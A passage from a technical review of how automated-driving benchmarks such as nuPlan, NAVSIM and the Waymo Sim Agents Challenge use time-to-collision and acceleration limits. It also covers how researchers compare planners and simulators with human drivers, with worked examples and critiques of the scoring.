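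Automated vehicles complicate the argument because they can react faster than people. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², a vehicle closing at 10 m/s needs a TTC of only about 0.8 seconds to avoid a collision. Its developer could therefore argue for a lower limit. However, the driver behind it still reacts at human speed, so a vehicle that routinely brakes this late shifts risk to that driver.

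*AgentDrive* classifies a simulated run as unsafe if its minimum TTC is under 0.5 seconds, or if the ego vehicle crashes or runs a red light. A run with a minimum TTC between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds is a near miss. The paper describes these limits as consistent with established standards, although they are well below those in most conflict studies. The benchmark also gives the language model that writes its scenarios a minimum TTC and a maximum acceleration for each difficulty level: 4.0 seconds and 2.5 m/s² for easy scenarios, 2.5 seconds and 4.0 m/s² for medium ones, and 1.5 seconds and 6.0 m/s² for hard ones.

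A low limit also leaves little room for measurement error. *AgentDrive* computes the gap from the vehicles' positions (Section 1). If these are the positions of their centres, two cars 4.5 m long touch when the computed gap is still 4.5 m. At any closing speed below 9 m/s, the computed TTC would fall to 0.5 seconds only after the cars had collided.

### Braking and swerving as warning signs

The argument for acceleration limits is that drivers usually brake or swerve very hard only when they have run out of time for a gentler response. Researchers rely on this to find near-crashes in thousands of hours of naturalistic driving recordings, which is too much video to watch in full.

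The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded volunteers driving around Washington, D.C. in the early 2000s, is the classic example. Its researchers flagged every moment when a car braked or sped up at 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²) or more, or accelerated sideways at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) or more. They also flagged braking at 0.5 g or more if the TTC to the vehicle ahead was 4 seconds or less. Analysts then watched video of these moments to decide which were near-crashes.

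The combined trigger, which requires both hard braking and a low TTC, helps show whether a driver braked because of a vehicle ahead. Braking at 5.5 m/s² behind a stopping truck sets it off, but braking equally hard for a plastic bag on an empty road does not, because there is no vehicle ahead and so no TTC. Most automated benchmarks test TTC and acceleration separately, and no analyst watches the video afterwards, so a limit that researchers used to find candidate events for review instead decides whether the driving was unsafe.

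### nuPlan

nuPlan (2023) is a benchmark for the planning software of automated vehicles, built on about 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. In its closed-loop challenges, the software drives scenarios of up to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. At every step, the benchmark moves the outlines of the ego vehicle and the other road users forward at their present speed and heading, 0.1 seconds at a time, for up to 3 seconds. The TTC is the first moment at which two outlines overlap. Road users ahead and crossing traffic always count, but those alongside count only if the ego vehicle is in an intersection or not fully inside one lane.

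The scenario fails the TTC test if TTC is 0.95 seconds or less at any of its 150 steps. The documentation gives no derivation for this limit.

The acceleration limits in nuPlan are part of a comfort test, which also limits jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) and how quickly the vehicle turns. Longitudinal acceleration must stay between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s² and lateral acceleration within 4.89 m/s² in either direction. The nuPlan team set all the limits from a dataset of trajectories driven by human experts, so they describe the range of ordinary human driving in those recordings, not the point where driving becomes dangerous.

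The difference matters most for lateral acceleration. On a curve with a radius of 200 m, a car travelling at 30 m/s has a lateral acceleration of 900 ÷ 200 = 4.5 m/s². This passes nuPlan's comfort test but exceeds 3.92 m/s², the threshold for an evasive manoeuvre in the definition that Singh and colleagues adopted. For braking, the evasive threshold is higher than the comfort limit, so a car that brakes at 4.5 m/s² fails the comfort test but stays below the 4.95 m/s² that would count as evasive.

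A planner scores zero for a scenario if it causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, leaves the drivable area, drives too far against oncoming traffic or makes too little progress. Otherwise its score depends on a weighted average, in which TTC and progress each have a weight of 5, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2.

### NAVSIM

NAVSIM is a benchmark for software that plans a car's path directly from camera images and other sensor data. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, describes its scoring. The planner receives data from one moment of a recorded drive and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements without reacting to it.

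At each step of 0.1 seconds, the benchmark projects the ego vehicle forward at constant speed and heading and checks for a collision at 0.3-second intervals along the projection. The planner passes only if the TTC stays above 0.9 seconds. If the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s towards a stationary queue, its projected positions are 4.5, 9 and 13.5 m ahead. If the queue is 13 m away, the last projection overlaps it and the planner fails. If the queue is 14 m away, the planner passes, although the car would have to brake immediately at 8 m/s² to stop in time.

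The TTC limits of 0.9 seconds in NAVSIM and 0.95 seconds in nuPlan are the same in practice. With steps of 0.1 seconds, TTC can't fall between 0.9 and 1.0. Both benchmarks therefore fail a vehicle whose projected outline overlaps another at 0.9 seconds and pass one whose first overlap comes later, though NAVSIM checks for overlap at only a third as many points.

Both limits are lenient. A human driver with a reaction time of one second could not avoid a collision from a TTC of 0.9 seconds by braking. The best defence of such a low limit is that almost nobody who crosses it was driving safely. Because the limit is so lenient, staying within it is weak evidence of safety.

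The first version of NAVSIM combines its tests into a single score:

score = collision × drivable area × (5 × TTC + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) ÷ 12

TTC and comfort each score 0 or 1, and progress is a fraction of the distance that a good rule-based planner could safely cover. Collision is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a crash with another road user, and 0.5 if it hits one object such as a traffic cone. A planner that passes every test and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 12 = 0.92. The same planner would score 0.50 if it failed only the TTC test, and 0.75 if it failed only the comfort test.

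### Do the limits separate good drivers from bad ones?

A useful limit should pass people who drive normally and fail a driver who ignores the traffic. Dauner and colleagues provide figures for this by scoring the human drivers in their recordings alongside a very simple planner that continues straight ahead at constant speed. They did so on all the scenes and on a filtered set of harder ones:

| Scenes | Driver | Passed TTC | Passed comfort | Overall score |
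|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Human | 97.9% | 99.9% | 90.9 |
| All | Constant speed | 88.8% | 100% | 78.7 |
| Filtered | Human | 100% | 99.9% | 94.9 |
| Filtered | Constant speed | 47.8% | 100% | 22.4 |

Much of the TTC limit's near-perfect result in the filtered scenes comes from the filter itself. Dauner and colleagues removed the scenes in which the human scored below 80 out of 100. A driver who fails the TTC test loses five of the 12 available points and can score at most 7 ÷ 12, or 58 out of 100. The filter therefore removed every scene in which the human failed the test, so the human pass rate had to be 100%. They also removed scenes in which the constant-speed planner scored above 80, which lowered that planner's pass rate.

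Both filtering steps are reasonable, since the first removes scenes with faulty labels and the second removes scenes that need no decisions. But only the unfiltered scenes test the limit fairly. In those scenes, the human drivers failed 2.1% of the time and the constant-speed planner failed 11.2% of the time, about five times as often.

Even the 2.1% failure rate for human drivers is probably too high. Since each scene lasts four seconds, it would mean that these drivers came within 0.9 seconds of a collision roughly once every three minutes. Dauner and colleagues attribute many of the human failures to wrongly drawn outlines around objects. The limit therefore seems to separate human drivers from the planner better than the raw figures suggest, although a planner that ignores all traffic should be easy to tell apart from a human.

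The acceleration limits barely distinguish one planner from another. A car that drives straight at constant speed has no acceleration, so it always passes the comfort test, even when it is about to hit something. Better planners also get nearly the same comfort scores as each other. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 planners on NAVSIM's standard test scenes. All but one passed the comfort test in at least 99.3% of scenes, while the pass rate for TTC ranged from 91.7% to 98.0%.

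AutoVLA had the highest TTC pass rate in that comparison, but it averaged 98.4 out of 100 on the collision test, below the 99.3 of the planner that Rao and colleagues trained on additional synthetic scenes. That planner passed the TTC test in 97.4% of scenes. AutoVLA had fewer close calls but more collisions, so a TTC pass rate needs to be read alongside the collision score.

The overall score is also a poor basis for claiming that a planner is safer than people. The best planner of Rao and colleagues scores 95.6, and *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) reports a human score of 94.8 on the same test scenes. But when Rao and colleagues scored the human trajectories in their training scenes, almost all of those below 95 had lost points in the weighted part of the score only because the drivers covered less ground than the rule-based planner would have. Developers can also train directly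 for the tests. Rao and colleagues used only trajectories with full marks for TTC and comfort, among other requirements, as targets for their planner.

### The objection that pass or fail ignores urgency

A TTC limit of, say, 0.9 seconds fails 0.1 and 0.8 seconds equally, but fails 0.89 and passes 0.91. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) criticize NAVSIM for treating all TTCs below its limit the same. Their example compares collisions predicted 0.1 and 1.4 seconds ahead, but the second would pass NAVSIM's published limit.

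The revised test records when the predicted collision would occur and compares that time with a limit for the scene's driving style: 0.8 seconds for aggressive driving, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative. The acceleration and jerk limits are 20% looser for aggressive driving and 20% tighter for conservative driving, so the strongest braking that passes is 4.9 m/s² for an aggressive driver and 3.2 m/s² for a conservative one.

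The revised TTC test is still pass or fail, so it does not distinguish 0.1 seconds from 0.7 in any style. It also did not separate the planners any better. Among the three that Hao and colleagues compared, the gap between the highest and lowest TTC results was 1.16 points under the old test and 1.08 under the new one. The step size may be one reason. If they kept NAVSIM's 0.3-second steps, the same paths would fail at limits of 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, because a collision predicted at 0.9 seconds fails both and one predicted at 1.2 passes both.

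Their results offer some support for TTC limits in general. When they told one planner to drive conservatively in every scene, it passed the TTC test in 95.0% of them, compared with 92.0% when they told it to drive aggressively, so the test responds to how cautiously a planner drives.

A limit that varies with driving style is harder to defend as a safety measure, because a passenger may prefer an aggressive driving style, but a pedestrian in front of the car has not agreed to a shorter margin.

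A better answer to the objection is to keep the limit and also report how far TTC fell below it. Time-integrated TTC from Section 2 does this, and counting the encounters below 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds would be even simpler. A pass-or-fail test still has an advantage for deciding whether a vehicle may go on the road, because a good result in one encounter cannot offset a very bad one in another.

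### The versions in use in late 2026

The nuPlan documentation lists version 1.2.2, from May 2023, as the latest software release. The acceleration limits in nuPlan are still widely used through NAVSIM, which adopted them unchanged.

Two versions of NAVSIM are in use, and Rao and colleagues report results on both. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version, which adds tests for traffic lights, wrong-way driving and lane keeping. It also replaces the comfort test with two others. The first includes the 1.5 seconds of human driving before the planner takes over, and the second checks that successive plans agree with each other. The second test is much harder to pass, and planners score between 73 and 88 on it in the results that Rao and colleagues list for the standard test scenes.

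According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the TTC test is essentially the same in both versions. However, its weight has fallen from 5 out of 12 to 5 out of 16, so a failure now lowers the score by 31 points out of 100 instead of 42. *EPDMS Metrics*, from the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, describes an adaptation of the second version with the same limits. At each check, this adaptation uses the other road users' recorded positions instead of assuming that they held their speed.

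The second version also does not penalize a planner for failing a test that the human driver failed in the same scene. Cao and colleagues added this rule because some of these failures come from faulty labels and others from sensible driving, such as briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. NAVSIM's developers later corrected how the software applied the rule, so scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. *DriveFuture* (2026) marks the earlier scores with an asterisk, and *CodeWAM* (2026) describes the corrected version.

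Under this rule, a planner can go below 0.9 seconds without penalty if the human driver did so in the same situation, so the limit is no longer absolute.

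## The case for matching human drivers

A TTC limit only shows whether a vehicle entered the most dangerous range. Two planners that always stay above 0.95 seconds both pass nuPlan's TTC test, even if one usually keeps 6 seconds and the other 1.1. Many researchers instead compare a driving model's TTCs and accelerations with those of human drivers in the same recorded scenes, and treat a close match as evidence that the model drives acceptably.

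### Why human driving is a reasonable target

Other road users expect vehicles to behave as if people were driving them. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, one 15 m behind the other, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the car in front brakes to a stop at 2 m/s², the driver behind can avoid a collision by braking at 2.4 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 5 m/s², the driver behind must brake at 8 m/s², about the limit on a dry road. An automated vehicle that brakes much harder than people do in the same situation endangers the driver behind, even when its own TTC is high. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse calls the goal of human-like driving "blending in" and argues that models which blend in are more likely to work on real roads, where they have to coordinate with people.

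People also crash rarely, about once every 530,000 miles at the 2013 US rate for reported crashes, so almost all recorded driving ends without a collision. A model that drove like people in every situation should crash about as rarely. Matching people in every situation is difficult, because ordinary recordings contain few of the moments in which people crash.

Matching moves the threshold from the TTC itself to the difference between the automated vehicle's TTC and a human driver's, and the researcher still has to choose it. No single TTC limit suits every closing speed, as Section 3 showed, but recorded drivers adjust their margins to the situation, so a target based on their driving adjusts too. Siebinga and colleagues argue for setting the maximum difference separately for each controller, for example by testing how wrong its predictions of other drivers can be before it stops driving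 safely.

The case for matching human drivers is strongest in simulated traffic, where the goal is to reproduce human behaviour. A developer testing an automated vehicle in simulation needs the other vehicles to react to it as people would. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) notes that vehicles replaying a recording seem far too aggressive, because they never deviate from their path, while vehicles that follow simple rules give way too readily. Either error distorts the test. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators use such rules or replays.

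Researchers also apply the idea to the model that drives the ego vehicle. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, 2026) adapted a model from Boston to Singapore using a map and basic traffic information, but no recordings of Singaporean drivers. They then judged it by how often it reached its destination and how closely it matched recorded drivers there. The adapted model reached its destination in over 90% of runs, up from 42%, and its realism score, taken from the Waymo challenge described below, rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. They offer several versions that balance the two measures differently, so they treat human likeness as one goal among others.

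### Average error, step by step

The simplest comparison works like this:

1. Choose scenes from naturalistic driving data, for example every approach to a slower vehicle.
2. Give the model the same start as the human driver, meaning the same road, speed, gap and surrounding traffic.
3. Run the model for the length of the recording.
4. Compute the TTC, longitudinal acceleration and lateral acceleration of both drivers at the same moments.
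5. Subtract the human value from the model's value at each moment, and average the differences.

The differences are usually larger in a closed-loop test, where each mistake carries over to the next moment. If either driver has no finite TTC at some moment, the researcher also needs one of Section 2's rules for infinite values.

With n matched moments, researchers use these averages:

mean signed error = Σ (model − human) ÷ n

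mean absolute error = Σ |model − human| ÷ n

root mean square error = √(Σ (model − human)² ÷ n)

Suppose a human and a model approach the same slow truck, and the researcher computes both TTCs once a second:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human TTC (s) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model TTC (s) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference (s) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

The differences add up to zero, so the mean signed error is 0. The mean absolute error is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.2 seconds. The squared differences add up to 8, so the root mean square error is √(8 ÷ 5) = 1.26 seconds. The largest difference makes up a third of the sum of absolute differences but half of the sum of squared differences.

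Both drivers have a minimum TTC of 4 seconds, so comparing minimum TTCs would show no difference either. But the human's TTC has recovered to 6 seconds by the end, while the model's is still 4.

The signed error is still useful because it gives the direction of the difference. A positive signed error in TTC means that the model kept longer times than the human on average. For braking, where acceleration is negative, a negative signed error means that the model braked harder. The two unsigned averages omit the direction, which matters most for safety. For example, a model whose TTC is always one second longer than the human's has the same mean absolute error as one whose TTC is always one second shorter, even though the second model is less cautious.

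### How much people differ from one another

To interpret an error of 1.2 seconds, a researcher needs to know how much two people would differ in the same situation. If two human drivers approaching similar trucks typically differ by 1.5 seconds, the model is within the normal range of human behaviour, but if they typically differ by 0.3 seconds, it drives quite differently from them.

To measure how much human drivers differ from one another, a researcher can search the recordings for pairs of scenes with nearly the same starting speed, gap, closing speed and road, then treat one driver in each pair as the model. The same five steps and averages then give a human-to-human error. Stricter matching leaves fewer pairs, but looser matching adds differences between the scenes, which inflates the baseline error and makes the model look better than it should.

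An error below the human-to-human baseline doesn't prove that a model drives more like a human than real drivers do. Suppose the TTCs of different people at the same point in similar scenes have a standard deviation of 1 second. Two randomly chosen drivers then differ by a root mean square of √2 = 1.41 seconds, while a model that always produced the average human TTC would differ from the drivers by a root mean square of only 1 second. Its error would be below the baseline even though it had none of the variety of real drivers, and it might drive as nobody does. For example, if half the drivers stay well back and the other half close in before overtaking, the average falls between the two groups.

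The model in the truck example, with a root mean square error of 1.26 seconds, would also be below this baseline. This would be reassuring about its typical margins but would not show whether the model ever drives like the most cautious or the most aggressive tenth of people.

Watching many people drive through the same scene would provide a baseline, but road recordings don't allow this because each recorded history has only one recorded future, as Waymo explains on *Sim Agents*, the web page of its simulation challenge. A driving simulator could put many volunteers in the same scene, but Siebinga and colleagues caution that people may drive differently there than in real traffic.

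### The right manoeuvre, then the right margins

Averages over whole drives also mix different manoeuvres, so the human's TTC while changing lanes may be compared with the model's TTC while braking behind the truck. Siebinga and colleagues give a worse example, in which a simulated car strays only a short distance sideways from the human's path but hits a vehicle in the next lane. Measured by distance error, that model would look nearly perfect.

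They therefore check a model in two stages. First, they ask whether it chose the same manoeuvre as the human, and discard runs where it did something no recorded driver did, such as crashing. Then they compare margins, including TTC, separately for each remaining manoeuvre.

Siebinga and colleagues tested a type of model from an earlier automated driving controller, which used it to predict what human drivers would do next. The model learns from a recorded drive how much the driver cared about keeping up speed, staying in the lane, staying on the road and avoiding other vehicles. It then chooses the actions that best satisfy those preferences. Siebinga and colleagues extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from the highD recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to a free right-hand lane, and the model does not include that rule.

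They trained a separate copy of the model on each lane change. Training failed on 2,302 of them, or 41%. The researchers then put each of the other 3,279 copies back into the scene it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of where the adjacent vehicles would go. These were the easiest conditions they could offer, and the results were still poor:

| What the model did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
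| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

If the failed training runs count as misses, the model reproduced fewer than a quarter of the original lane changes.

In the second stage, Siebinga and colleagues compared inverse TTC and time headway (which they call time gap) at the moment the car crossed the lane marking. The model crossed at shorter TTCs than the humans and with shorter headways on average. Across 1,076 matched pairs, both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, but they were small by the usual statistical standards, at 0.30 standard deviations for inverse TTC and 0.23 for headway.

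The order of the stages matters because a researcher who looked only at the margins of successful lane changes would report that the model cuts in slightly closer than people do, and would miss that it crashed in more than a quarter of all runs. When the model stayed in its lane, it also closed in on the vehicle ahead and tailgated it, while human drivers drifted back and forth around a preferred distance.

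The study also shows how recording errors become part of the human standard. Siebinga and colleagues limited the model's acceleration along the road to the extremes recorded in highD, −6.63 and 20.06 m/s². The second is almost certainly a tracking error, because it is about 2 g, which no ordinary car can reach by accelerating or braking.

### Comparing whole distributions

Instead of subtracting values moment by moment, a researcher can sort all the human TTCs into bins, do the same with the model's TTCs, and compare the two histograms. In the truck example, with bins one second wide, the shares are:

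| TTC | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s | 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The histogram overlap is the sum of the smaller share in each bin, here 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.6. An overlap of 1 means the histograms are identical, and 0 means they have no bin in common.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs the other way, with 0 for identical histograms. If p and q are the human and model shares in a bin and m is their average, then:

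divergence = ½ Σ p log(p ÷ m) + ½ Σ q log(q ÷ m)

With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1, and the truck example gives 0.17. Both measures respond to rare events if there are enough readings to fill the outer bins. A model whose TTC never gets short will differ from human drivers in those bins even if its average is the same.

Neither overlap nor divergence accounts for when each TTC occurred. Suppose another model's TTCs were 4, 5, 6, 6 and 5 seconds. Its histogram would be identical to the human's, giving an overlap of 1 and a divergence of 0, but its mean absolute error against the human would again be 1.2 seconds. Ignoring timing is a strength if the model did the same thing slightly later, which may be equally good driving, but a weakness if it braked after the danger had passed.

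Pooling many scenes into one histogram can also hide errors, because a model can brake hard in the wrong scenes and still have the right overall share of hard braking. Montali and colleagues found that comparisons at the level of a whole dataset were not very sensitive. In *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) produced 63 variants of two traffic simulators and scored each in two ways, scene by scene and against the pooled recordings. The two scores for speed and acceleration were negatively correlated, so variants that looked more human by one method tended to look less human by the other. The researchers attribute this to slow traffic dominating the pooled data, which means a simulator loses points for driving fast on a fast road.

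### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

Waymo's public competition compares simulated distributions with recorded driving in each of 44,920 test scenes. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, then simulate the next eight seconds 32 times for up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Each simulation has 80 steps, so every simulated vehicle yields 2,560 values of each quantity. These values form a histogram, and the score depends on how probable the human driver's recorded values are under it.

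If p(t) is the share of simulated values that fall in the same bin as the human's value at step t, and T is the number of recorded steps, then for one road user:

score for one quantity = exp(Σ log p(t) ÷ T)

The score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. Suppose the 32 futures produced the model's histogram in the truck example. The human's TTCs of 6, 5, 4, 5 and 6 seconds would have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the score would be 0.23. If all 32 futures were copies of the human's drive, the probabilities would be 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the score would be 0.35. Even a perfect copy scores below 1, because a driver whose TTC varies spreads the probability over several bins.

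The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = Σ weight × score for each quantity, averaged over all scenes

Waymo currently lists these quantities:

| Group | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, linear acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration |
| Interaction | Collision, distance to the nearest object, TTC |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running a red light |

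The red-light test arrived in the 2025 version, which also restricted TTC to vehicles.

The challenge does not score lateral acceleration, which equals speed times yaw rate. It scores speed and yaw rate separately, without regard to timing. If a driver slows to 10 m/s and then turns at 0.3 radians per second, the lateral acceleration is 3 m/s². A model that turned at the same rate while still travelling at 20 m/s, and slowed down afterwards, would reach 6 m/s² but could have the same histograms of speed and yaw rate.

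The score is supposed to measure human likeness, but in 2023 collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other quantity, so TTC and linear acceleration counted for about 9% each. Their combined influence is still limited. According to Cornelisse, collisions and road departures later came to count for 25% each, or half the score together. The four motion quantities, including linear acceleration, count for 20% together, and TTC shares the remaining 30% with other quantities.

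The results from 2023 are the most detailed for TTC and acceleration:

| Simulated drivers | TTC | Linear acceleration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 0.734 | 0.044 | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and heading | 0.737 | 0.058 | 0.287 |
| MVTE, the winning entry | 0.832 | 0.222 | 0.645 |
| 32 copies of the recorded drive | 0.881 | 0.330 | 0.722 |

The random model put every road user within a metre or two of the test vehicle's starting position. It scored 0.000 for collisions but 0.734 for TTC, probably because most vehicles are not closing on anything most of the time, so even an absurd simulation often matches the recording in having no short TTC. A TTC score of 0.83 is therefore much less impressive than it seems. MVTE closed 67% of the gap between the random model's score and that of the copied recordings for TTC, and 62% for acceleration.

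Montali and colleagues treat 0.722, the score of the copied recordings, as the practical upper limit. It is the closest thing the challenge has to a human baseline, but it differs from the human-to-human error above because it is the score a simulator would get if it knew exactly what the recorded driver was about to do, which no second human driver could know.

Varied predictions raise a model's score for matching human drivers, whereas average error is lowest for a model that always outputs the average. When Montali and colleagues had one prediction model generate 32 different futures instead of repeating its most likely one, its score rose by 11%.

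Scores from different years are not comparable. In the 2024 results, a model that extends each road user's last motion scored 0.7555 for TTC, 0.1661 for linear acceleration and 0.3985 overall, according to *BehaviorGPT* (2024). A similar constant-speed model scored far lower on acceleration in 2023. Waymo has changed how it smooths speed and acceleration, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

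Recent entries have very similar scores. In a comparison by Xiao and colleagues on the 2025 version, six leading simulators scored between 0.778 and 0.785 overall, between 0.485 and 0.493 for the motion group, and between 0.805 and 0.811 for the interaction group. Differences this small are hard to interpret, especially because some of the recordings contain errors.

### Losing points by not crashing

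For collisions, each simulated future is classified by whether the vehicle collides. If the recorded driver did not collide and the simulated driver collides in 2 of 32 futures, the score is about 30 ÷ 32 = 0.94. If the recording shows a collision, a simulator that never produces one scores close to zero for that vehicle.

Cornelisse sampled 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data and found an apparent collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and an apparent road departure in 16.3%. Since the recordings show normal driving, the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors.

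Cornelisse then scored a hypothetical driver who copied the recordings exactly, except that they never collided or left the road. This driver received 0.72, a lower score than a driver who also copied the errors, and would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. That ranking is only approximate because the leaderboard uses different scenes, but avoiding the errors clearly lowered the score.

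The rule also doesn't account for severity. Copied recordings scored 0.82 on a cleaned set without collisions. The score fell to 0.57 when Cornelisse added one collision to each of the 32 futures, but it barely changed with a collision at every step of a single future.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*, found the same problem while training a simulator to drive more safely. In one scene, measurement noise made the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. Their original model left the road in 6.7% of its simulated futures for that scene and scored 0.700, while a safer version left it in 0.5% and scored 0.550. After checking the validation scenes by hand, they estimated that such errors affect about 6% of them.

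Across their whole validation sample, safer driving sometimes lowered the score and sometimes raised it:

| Training method | Collision rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.4% | 0.724 |
| REINFORCE | 8.7% | 0.694 |
| A2C | 7.5% | 0.703 |
| GRPO | 9.3% | 0.728 |

REINFORCE, A2C and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods, which train a model by rewarding good outcomes, in this case avoiding collisions. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower scores of REINFORCE and A2C to the models being overly cautious and producing futures that were all alike. GRPO also penalised the model for moving too far from its original, more human behaviour, and it improved both safety and the score. Safety and human likeness are therefore compatible in most scenes, but a developer who optimises only for the score may reject a safer model.

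Some penalty for perfect driving is deliberate when scoring simulated traffic. Montali and colleagues note that some drivers are distracted and that a badly driven automated vehicle should sometimes collide with simulated traffic. A simulator without human mistakes would make the vehicle under test look safer than it is. This reasoning does not justify penalizing the vehicle under test for perfect driving, because people want it to crash less often than human drivers do.

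### Thinner traffic makes TTC look better

Xiao and colleagues built RosettaSim to simulate longer drives of about 31 seconds. In that time, many vehicles leave the area around the ego vehicle, and others should replace them. RosettaSim and InfGen add new vehicles during the drive, but SMART and CAT-K do not, so their simulated roads gradually empty.

After the first few seconds, the simulated and recorded vehicles no longer correspond one to one. The researchers therefore cut each simulation into short segments, searched the recordings for the most similar real scenes, and measured how well the distributions agreed. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, though these figures are not on the same scale as Waymo's leaderboard:

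| Simulator | Adds new vehicles | TTC | Linear acceleration | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfGen | Yes | 0.922 | 0.572 | 0.846 |
| RosettaSim | Yes | 0.944 | 0.932 | 0.879 |
| SMART | No | 0.958 | 0.915 | 0.963 |
| CAT-K | No | 0.959 | 0.913 | 0.960 |

RosettaSim matched human acceleration best, but the two simulators whose roads emptied as they ran scored better on TTC and collisions. Xiao and colleagues argue that having fewer vehicles inflates those scores by reducing the chances of a close encounter.

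A shorter test supports the argument. In Waymo's standard eight-second test, with the addition of new vehicles switched off, RosettaSim's interaction score was 0.8105, practically the same as CAT-K's 0.8106 and above SMART's 0.8089. The gap in the longer test therefore probably comes from the vehicles that RosettaSim adds. They may make traffic denser, or the simulator may place some of them badly, but the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

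Time-to-collision (TTC) depends partly on how many vehicles are on the road, so researchers can make comparisons fairer by also checking the number of vehicles. RosettaSim scored 0.785 on a measure of how many vehicles enter and leave, compared with 0.718 for SMART and 0.719 for CAT-K. This put it ahead when Xiao and colleagues combined traffic flow with behaviour. On real roads too, an automated vehicle that drives mostly at quiet hours will have better TTCs than commuters without driving any better.

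### Reacting at the right time but braking too hard

*Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) shows why TTC and acceleration should be used together. It compares simulators that generate both the camera images an automated vehicle would see and the behaviour of the vehicles around it. The comparison used 288 difficult scenes in which planners had failed NAVSIM's tests. In each scene, the same driving software controlled the ego vehicle for six seconds while the surrounding vehicles, 1,715 across all scenes, reacted to it.

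Whenever one of these vehicles sped up or slowed down, the researchers recorded its TTC at the start of the reaction, its peak acceleration during the reaction, and its speed relative to the other vehicle at the end. The first quantity resembles Hydén's time to accident. They then calculated the histogram overlap with the recorded drivers:

| Simulator | TTC at start | Peak acceleration | Relative speed at end | Vehicles that collided |
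|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniNWM | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 23.1% |
| RealEngine | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 12.7% |
| World Engine | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 10.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 9.7% |

On TTC alone, World Engine's drivers were almost indistinguishable from people. But their median peak acceleration was 4.7 m/s², against 2.3 m/s² in the recordings, so they reacted at about the right time but twice as hard. RealEngine's drivers slowed down too often, in 73% of their reactions compared with 46% for the recorded drivers, and covered 27% less distance. OmniNWM's very low overlap for acceleration is less certain because the researchers estimated its vehicles' motion from generated video, which adds measurement error.

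The strong result for the simulator by Hu and colleagues should be discounted somewhat, because they trained it to match the recorded distributions of the same three quantities on which they then scored it, although they tested it on new scenes. A version trained only to imitate recorded drivers already had a TTC overlap of 0.96, but its vehicles slowed down in 66% of their reactions, so the additional training mainly corrected how the vehicles reacted.

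Collision rates are harder to game, and they barely improved. The average divergence from human behaviour fell by 85% compared with World Engine, from 0.0485 to 0.0074, but the share of vehicles that collided fell only from 10.4% to 9.7%. Simulated drivers closely matched people on TTC, peak acceleration and relative speed, yet they collided almost three times as often. The share in the recordings was 3.5%, which includes every overlap between vehicle outlines, even those caused by measurement error.

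## The case for judging by crashes and closed-loop tests

The main argument for judging a driving system by its crashes is that human-like TTCs and accelerations do not guarantee human-like safety, as the collision rate of Hu and colleagues' simulated drivers illustrates. A system can also keep long TTCs behind other cars and then turn left into oncoming traffic. On this view, the two measures may help locate a problem, but safety should be judged by closed-loop tests hard enough to produce crashes, or by the crash records of vehicles on the road.

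An October 2026 assessment at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, strongly supports this view. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests. The first resembles a driving-licence exam, with a fixed list of situations that any driver should handle. The second puts the ego vehicle into simulated city traffic and estimates how often it crashes per mile. *Part II*, by the same team (2026), applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source Autoware system.

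### Choosing the cut-ins

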